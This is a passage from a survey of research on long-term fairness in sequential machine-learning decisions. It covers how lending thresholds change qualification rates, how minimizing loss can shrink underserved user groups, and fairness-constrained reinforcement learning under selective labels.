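The lender in Mouzannar's model accepts exactly the qualified people, which requires knowing who they are. Zhang and Liu note that this is not feasible in practice and treat the model as an ideal case. They and five co-authors later dropped the assumption in *How Do Fair Decisions Fare in Long-term Qualification?* (Zhang, Tu and colleagues, 2020). In that paper's model, the decision-maker can't see who is qualified. It sees only a feature, such as a credit score, that tends to be higher for qualified people, and it accepts everyone who scores above a threshold. As a result, it accepts some unqualified people and rejects some qualified ones.

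Four probabilities describe how each group responds to decisions. Each is the chance that a person will be qualified in the next round, given whether they are qualified now and whether they are accepted. Unlike Mouzannar and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues let these probabilities differ between groups. Acceptance can raise the chance of being qualified by giving people resources or encouragement (what Zhang and colleagues call the "leg-up" effect), or lower it by making them complacent (the "lack of motivation" effect).

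To see why this matters, suppose 30% of a group is qualified. At the original threshold, 80% of its qualified members and 20% of its unqualified members are above the line. A fairness rule lowers the threshold, and the figures become 90% and 40%. In the leg-up case, accepted people have a 90% chance of being qualified next time if they are qualified now and a 40% chance if they aren't, compared with 70% and 20% for rejected people. In the other case, these chances are reversed. The group's next qualification rate is then:

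| | Original threshold | Lower threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance gives a leg-up | 42.6% | 46.0% |
| Acceptance reduces motivation | 47.4% | 44.0% |

The same change in the rule helps the group in one case and hurts it in the other. Zhang and colleagues find that in the long run, too, a fairness rule can narrow or widen the gap in qualification rates, depending on what drives people's responses and how group membership affects the features. Anyone choosing a rule therefore needs to know which effect is stronger in that setting, and they cannot learn this from the model.

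In this model, the decision-maker knows the exact probability that a person with a given feature is qualified, though not whether any particular person is. A real lender would have to estimate this probability from data, and selective labels make that harder. The experiments also combine real but static datasets with simulated responses, so they do not test how people actually react.

### Long-run costs for the decision-maker

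Fairness rules usually reduce the decision-maker's profit or accuracy on existing data. Two papers from 2026 examine whether this loss remains once the population has changed.

In *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (November 2026) compare rules that give fairness a weight from 0 to 1, and judge each rule by the population it creates. Their most favourable result concerns Rawlsian fairness, which reduces the burden on the worse-off group without lowering anyone's acceptance rate. If accepting a disadvantaged applicant at the lender's break-even point leaves that person less costly to the lender than a rejection would, ignoring fairness is a mistake even for the lender, because some fairer rule is at least as good for both sides and better for one.

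A lender that earns 1 from a repaid loan and loses 5 from a default breaks even on average when the borrower's repayment probability is 83%. If a borrower at that point repays and the probability rises to 90%, the next loan has an expected profit of 0.4. If the borrower defaults, the lender can refuse the next application and lose nothing more. The lender therefore gains from the borrower's improvement without bearing the future cost of a decline.

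Valdrighi and colleagues tested this with 500,000 simulated applicants based on the same 2003 credit data. A default cost an applicant 150 points and a rejection cost 50. They varied the reward for repaying:

| Points gained by repaying | Fairness weights that are worse than a higher weight | Threshold for Black applicants at the lowest weight that avoids this |
|---|---|---|
| 37.5 | below about 0.09 | about 620 |
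| 75 | below about 0.19 | about 580 |
| 150 | below about 0.27 | about 550 |

The profit-maximising threshold for Black applicants was about 655, and the threshold for white applicants did not change. When fairness meant equalising the two groups' rejection rates, the threshold for white applicants also rose, from about 600 to 700 at a weight near 0.4. In the setting with a 75-point reward, the lost business outweighed the gains, so the lender did best by ignoring fairness.

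The gains therefore come from lending more, rather than from narrowing the gap. In this model, the lender benefits from accepting more applicants near the break-even point in both groups, so a lender that planned one round ahead would lower both thresholds even without a fairness rule.

Valdrighi and colleagues also warn that the decision-maker can benefit from people becoming less qualified. They simulated an extreme case in which scores never rise and fall by 150 points after a default. Fairer rules never reduced the lender's loss when it counted only the results of loans the lender made. When the loss measured accuracy, giving fairness a small weight reduced it even though Black applicants' qualifications fell, because applicants who defaulted became easier to reject correctly. Equal opportunity can be misleading in a similar way. If rejection damages people's qualifications more than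 default does, rejecting more people can improve the measure, because they stop counting as qualified people whom the lender turned away.

This analysis covers only one update of the population, whereas Jabbari and Wang consider many rounds in *Price of Fairness in Short-Term and Long-Term Algorithmic Selections* (May 2026). They define fairness as a limit on the gap between the groups' average scores, and the price of fairness as the largest share of profit a decision-maker could lose by obeying that limit. In a single round, this price can approach 100% as the permitted gap approaches zero, even if the groups start out almost identical.

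Over many rounds, the profit a lender gives up for fairness can be close to zero. The policy that achieves this lends to people whose scores are expected to rise on average, even if those loans lose money at first. Their scores climb towards the maximum, where lending to them is most profitable, and the gap between the groups shrinks.

The proof needs strong assumptions. In one version, everyone eligible for investment must already be very unlikely to fail. If scores run from 0 to 100 and the advantaged group leads by 10 points, the highest failure probability allowed could be 1% or lower. By contrast, loans in the lending example above help people on average even if they default almost a third of the time. Another version drops this condition but requires the decision-maker to try each person many times before updating their score. If success adds one point and failure removes two, a process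 with 100 rounds would need about 70 trials per person in each round. Both versions also need the permitted gap to be large enough to allow for people who receive no investment.

Jabbari and Wang's results are more encouraging than these conditions suggest. They simulated a million applicants over 100 rounds, without meeting all of the assumptions. The investment policy reduced the gap and earned more than either a policy that maximised immediate profit or two policies that limited the gap in every round. Because the investment policy contains no fairness constraint, its success is evidence for patient lending, but gives little support to the idea that enforcing equality in every round does not cost lenders much.

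## When decisions change who stays in the data

The lending models above assume that everyone comes back for the next round. But people who get poor service may leave, as in the voice-assistant example, and the organisation then retrains its model without their data.

### How a group shrinks

Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, model this loop with one equation for each group:

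N(t+1) = N(t) · ν(L) + b.

N is the number of users in the group, L is their average loss (how badly the model's predictions fit them), and b is the number of new users who join each round. The retention rate ν(L) falls as the loss rises. In each round, the company chooses the model with the lowest average loss across all current users.

Here is an invented example. A product has a single setting between 0 and 1. The ideal setting is 0 for group A and 1 for group B, and a user's loss is the squared distance from the ideal. The retention rate is 1 minus the loss, and each group gains 100 users a round. With 600 users in A and 400 in B, the setting with the lowest average loss is 0.4, which is B's share of users. The loss is 0.16 for A and 0.36 for B, so the next round has:

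- 600 × 0.84 + 100 = 604 users in A
- 400 × 0.64 + 100 = 356 users in B

B's share is now 37%, so the company moves the setting further towards A. The table compares this with a company that keeps the setting at 0.5, which gives both groups a loss of 0.25.

| Round | Lowest average loss, A / B | Setting fixed at 0.5, A / B |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 600 / 400 | 600 / 400 |
| 1 | 604 / 356 | 550 / 400 |
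| 2 | 621 / 315 | 513 / 400 |
| 3 | 651 / 276 | 484 / 400 |

With the fixed setting, both groups approach 400 users. Choosing it raises the company's average loss only slightly at the start, from 0.24 to 0.25, but in the long run the company has far fewer users than if it had kept minimizing average loss. In that case, the setting approaches 0, almost nobody in A leaves, and A grows without limit, while B falls to the 100 newcomers who arrive each round and then quit. A company that cares only about its total number of users therefore has no reason to protect B in this example.

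Starting with equal groups doesn't prevent the divergence. With 400 users in each group, the best setting is 0.5 and the numbers stay the same. If A has 401 users and B has 399, the setting moves slightly towards A, which raises A's retention rate by 1/800 and keeps another half a user. A's surplus over 400 then grows from 1 to 1.25 in the next round, and continues to grow by about 25% a round at first. Had the setting stayed at 0.5, the surplus would have shrunk to 0.75, because a quarter of users leave each round. The balanced state is therefore an unstable equilibrium, and chance fluctuations are enough to upset it.

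Hashimoto and colleagues derive a general condition for this instability. A balanced state is more likely to be unstable if improving the model for one group makes it much worse for another, if users are quick to leave when their loss rises, and if few users leave otherwise.

### Protecting the worst-served users

Their remedy, distributionally robust optimization, doesn't require the company to know who belongs to which group. The company picks the model with the lowest loss under the worst reweighting of its users, within a limit on how much the weights can change. It sets the limit by guessing the smallest share of users, α, that any group might have. The limit then allows a reweighting that counts only that group, so the group's loss can't exceed the worst-case loss. In practice, the algorithm ignores users whose loss is below some threshold and minimizes the squared amount by which the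 other users' losses exceed it.

In the invented example, this method gives a setting of exactly 0.5 when α is 0.4 or less, because any other setting would leave one of the groups with a loss above 0.25.

If the worst-case loss stays low enough, every group is guaranteed to keep more than a share α of users in every round. How low it must be depends on how users react to losses and on each group's share of the newcomers. *Fairness in Learning-Based Sequential Decision Algorithms* notes that this condition is hard to verify in practice. Verifying it is especially hard for a company that doesn't record group membership, since it can't count each group's newcomers.

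Hashimoto and colleagues first tested the method on two simulated groups that each gained 1,000 users a round. With ordinary training, the model was at first similarly accurate for both groups, but in most runs its accuracy for one group fell rapidly after about 300 rounds. With robust training, accuracy stayed at about 80%. Even when the minority made up 1% of users, the robust model was about 75% accurate for them.

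They then asked 1,000 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to retype tweets using an autocomplete system. The tweets were in either African-American English or Standard American English. Afterwards the workers rated the system from 1 to 5 and said whether they would keep using it. In a simulation based on their answers, robust training raised median satisfaction for African-American English from 3.7 to 4.0 and retention from 0.7 to 0.85. Both fell slightly for Standard American English.

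These workers are the only real people in any of the retention experiments described here. The evidence from them is indirect because they only said what they would do, and nobody observed whether they left. The experiment also assigned them a dialect instead of recruiting people who speak it.

Hashimoto and colleagues consider their method unsuitable for loans, criminal justice and admissions. The users with the highest losses may not match the groups that have historically faced discrimination. These users may also be outliers, or fakes created by an attacker, and the method would still give them extra weight.

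### Fairness rules that equalize the wrong thing

Hashimoto and colleagues show that a group can shrink when there is no fairness rule. *Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making* (Zhang, Tekin and colleagues, 2019) shows that this can also happen under a fairness rule. In the paper's main model, the decision-maker accepts everyone above a threshold, which may differ between groups. In each round, the decision-maker minimizes the total error rate subject to a fairness rule.

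A rule such as demographic parity ties the two thresholds together, so that raising one means raising the other. The rule usually doesn't allow both group a and group b to have their best thresholds, so the decision-maker has to compromise. The compromise that minimizes total error still favours the larger group. If a's share of the population grows, the compromise moves closer to a's best threshold, a's error rate falls, more of its members stay, and its share grows again.

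Zhang and colleagues prove that the gap in group shares keeps widening under these conditions:

- The decision-maker minimizes total loss one round at a time, weighting each group by its current size.
- People leave because of that same loss.
- The groups' features don't change.
- The groups start in proportion to their arrivals and are still growing, as with a new product.
- One group has a higher retention rate in the first round.

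The result covers demographic parity, equal false positive rates, and the use of one threshold for everyone. It also covers people who leave because their group's correct acceptances don't outnumber its wrong ones by enough. This difference equals the group's qualification rate minus its error rate, according to a footnote in the paper. With fixed features, people who leave for this reason are therefore in effect reacting to errors.

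In the long run, the ratio of the groups' sizes approaches

(arrivals in a / arrivals in b) × (departure rate in b / departure rate in a).

If both groups have equal arrivals and their retention rates are 90% and 60%, the long-run ratio of their sizes is 0.4/0.1, or four to one. Zhang and colleagues write that a group may disappear entirely from the data. But with steady arrivals, its share can reach zero only if the other group's retention rate reaches 100%, as in the invented example.

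If errors drive people away, equalized loss keeps the groups in proportion to their arrivals, because equal error rates produce equal departure rates. By the same logic, demographic parity would do this if rejections drove people away. Both claims assume that the two groups react alike. If a 20% error rate drove away 10% of one group and 20% of the other, the first group would still end up twice as large as the second, relative to their arrivals, under equalized loss.

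Equalized loss can also balance group sizes without helping either group. Suppose the lowest achievable error rates are 10% in one group and 20% in the other, the retention rate is 1 minus the error rate, and each group gains 100 people a round. With no fairness rule and a separate threshold for each group, the groups settle at 1,000 and 500 people. Under equalized loss, the decision-maker has to raise the first group's error rate to 20%, so both groups settle at 500. This closes the representation gap by shrinking the first group, while the second group's size and error rate stay the same.

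In simulations with invented data, every rule except equalized loss left the population severely skewed, in some cases towards the group with fewer arrivals. Small changes in arrivals could lead to very different outcomes. Zhang and colleagues also trained classifiers on US census records to predict who earned more than $50,000. These records don't include departures, so the model's equation generated them.

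If the decision-maker knows how people respond, it can search for a suitable fairness criterion. It finds the pairs of decision rules, one for each group, under which both group sizes stabilize, then keeps the pairs that bring the ratio of group sizes closest to the ratio of arrivals. This works even when several factors affect who stays, such as accuracy and acceptance rates, and no standard criterion matches them.

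The method is based only on the eventual group sizes, and in simulations the chosen rules were unfair at first. Its benchmark for fairness is arrivals from each group, so if few members of a group ever sign up, a small share for that group counts as fair.

### When people's features change too

Decisions can change people's features and the sizes of their groups at the same time. Zhang and Liu describe how this might happen in lending. If a fairness rule leads to loans that lower a group's credit scores, more of its members may stop applying. As the group shrinks, the lender makes relatively more loans to its less qualified members to satisfy the rule, and scores fall further.

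Zhang and colleagues analyse two related cases. In one, people whom the algorithm judges more accurately than before become a larger part of their group, which changes its mix of qualified and unqualified members. In the other, people who face more errors than before try to change their features so that the algorithm classifies them correctly. In both cases, the gap in group shares can widen faster than it would with fixed features, even though people in the second case are trying to reduce the errors they face.

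The survey doesn't mention that this result requires the features to change slowly compared with the group shares and the decision rules. The theorem also assumes that people leave because of errors, so it doesn't cover the lending case, where they leave after their scores fall.

### Learning how people respond

To choose the right criterion, a decision-maker has to know what makes people stay. Zhang and Liu call this challenging because the information is usually incomplete. In their 2024 review, Gohar and colleagues still described long-term fairness under unknown dynamics as largely unexplored.

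Reinforcement learning offers a way to learn how people respond while making decisions about them. It describes the problem as a Markov decision process, which has four main parts. In lending, they could be:

- the state: an applicant's credit score and group
- the action: approving or rejecting the loan
- the transition probabilities: how likely each new score is, given the current state and the action
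- the reward: the lender's profit in that round

The algorithm tries to maximize total reward over time, so it may accept a loss now to reach a better state later.

Zhang and Liu summarise two early studies. Shahin Jabbari and co-authors (2017) extend meritocratic fairness from bandits to this setting. Their algorithm may favour one action over another only if the favoured action has a higher long-term reward. The algorithm becomes nearly optimal after a limited number of steps, and stricter fairness requires more steps. Since the reward belongs to the decision-maker, this rule doesn't protect a group that is less profitable in the long run.

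Wen, Bastani and Topcu (2019), in *Algorithms for Fairness in Sequential Decision Making*, add a second reward, which goes to the person affected by the decision. They require its total over time to be roughly equal across groups. They call this demographic parity, although it differs from equal acceptance rates. If the transition probabilities are unknown, their algorithm starts from a cautious policy, explores for a while, and then commits to the best policy it has found. It stays within the permitted unfairness with high probability, even while exploring.

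This approach, which Wen and colleagues themselves call naïve, protects people during learning, but building the first policy requires conservative assumptions about the dynamics. The performance guarantee also compares the algorithm only with policies whose fairness gap is at most a quarter of the permitted gap.

### Unknown dynamics

Yin, Raab and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Term Fairness with Unknown Dynamics*, treat the whole population as the state and the choice of classifier as the action. Their algorithm, L-UCBFair, learns over K episodes of H rounds each. With high probability, its total lost reward and total excess unfairness both grow no faster than order H²√(d³K), ignoring logarithms, where d is the number of quantities describing the state and action. The bounds on the averages per episode shrink as 1/√K, so halving them takes four times as many episodes.

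The dynamics are unknown, but the guarantee needs strong assumptions about them. The transition probabilities, rewards and fairness measure must all be linear in a known set of quantities, and the dynamics must not change over time. In the experiments, a neural network estimated these quantities before online learning began. The algorithm also has to observe the full population, including who is qualified, but a lender can't observe whether the people it rejects are qualified.

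Yin and colleagues tested L-UCBFair on simulated populations, some based on census data. Classifiers that optimized only one round ahead led to unequal qualification rates and lower long-term rewards. L-UCBFair raised qualification rates in both groups, as did a more flexible deep-learning method without guarantees. In one simulation, high acceptance rates made people less likely to qualify, and L-UCBFair gave up reward early on to avoid this. The reward was the share of people correctly accepted, so the algorithm turned away some qualified applicants early on so that more people would qualify later.

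An episode in the census-based simulation had 150 rounds. If each round were a month, one episode would take more than 12 years, and the algorithm needs many episodes. Each simulated episode also began with a randomly chosen population, but a real lender can't start again with a new population. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that only deployment on real people could truly validate the approach, and that this may be "practically and ethically fraught".

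### Selective labels in a changing population

*Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, May 2026) drops the assumption that the decision-maker sees every outcome. It shows that measuring fairness only among accepted people can hide unfairness completely, because their acceptance rate is 100% in every group and so equal opportunity always seems to hold.

Their algorithm, SELLF, uses a second model to predict the missing outcomes, but errors in these predictions can distort the measured gap. Suppose half of each group is qualified, and the lender rejects 60% of one group and 20% of the other. If the model overestimates the qualification rate among rejected people by 10 percentage points in both groups, the measured rates are 56% and 52%, so a 4-point gap appears where none exists. SELLF limits this distortion by accepting more people from groups where its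 predictions are unreliable, and by keeping accepted and rejected people from becoming too different.

The theory requires that anyone who might be rejected also had some chance of acceptance under an earlier policy. It also assumes that the dynamics stay the same. Valdrighi and colleagues tested SELLF in simulations based on real data about credit, reoffending and school exams. In the lending simulation, the lender started with 1,000 units of resources:

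| Method | Gap in equal opportunity | Lender's average resources |
|---|---|---|
| Maximizing profit | 0.38 | 1,625 |
| Three methods that measure fairness among accepted people | 0.30 to 0.41 | 1,627 to 1,630 |
| A fairness method that sees every outcome | 0.05 | 1,157 |
| SELLF | 0.03 | 1,246 |

SELLF nearly eliminated the gap, but the lender's average gain was about 60% smaller than under profit maximization. In the school simulation, no method met the target of 0.05, and the best results were 0.12.

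Exploration also harms some borrowers. SELLF approves riskier applicants partly to learn about them, and each default in the simulation lowers the borrower's credit score. In the reoffending simulation, exploring means granting bail to people who may commit new crimes. Valdrighi and colleagues note that learning through live decisions may be infeasible when the stakes are high, and suggest learning from historical data instead. They also return every simulated person to the pool after a decision, so SELLF addresses missing outcomes but not the problem of people leaving for unknown reasons.

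In October, the same three researchers proposed a method that doesn't rely on random acceptances (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026, *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*). They point out that SELLF can't handle a lender that accepts everyone above a threshold. Their new method assumes the worst about rejected applicants, within known limits on how likely they are to repay. In a lending simulation, it came close to the results of retraining with every outcome visible. But the lender needs reliable limits for people it has never accepted. Limits of 0% and 100% are always correct but uninformative, and the method's error bound is tighter when the limits are narrower.
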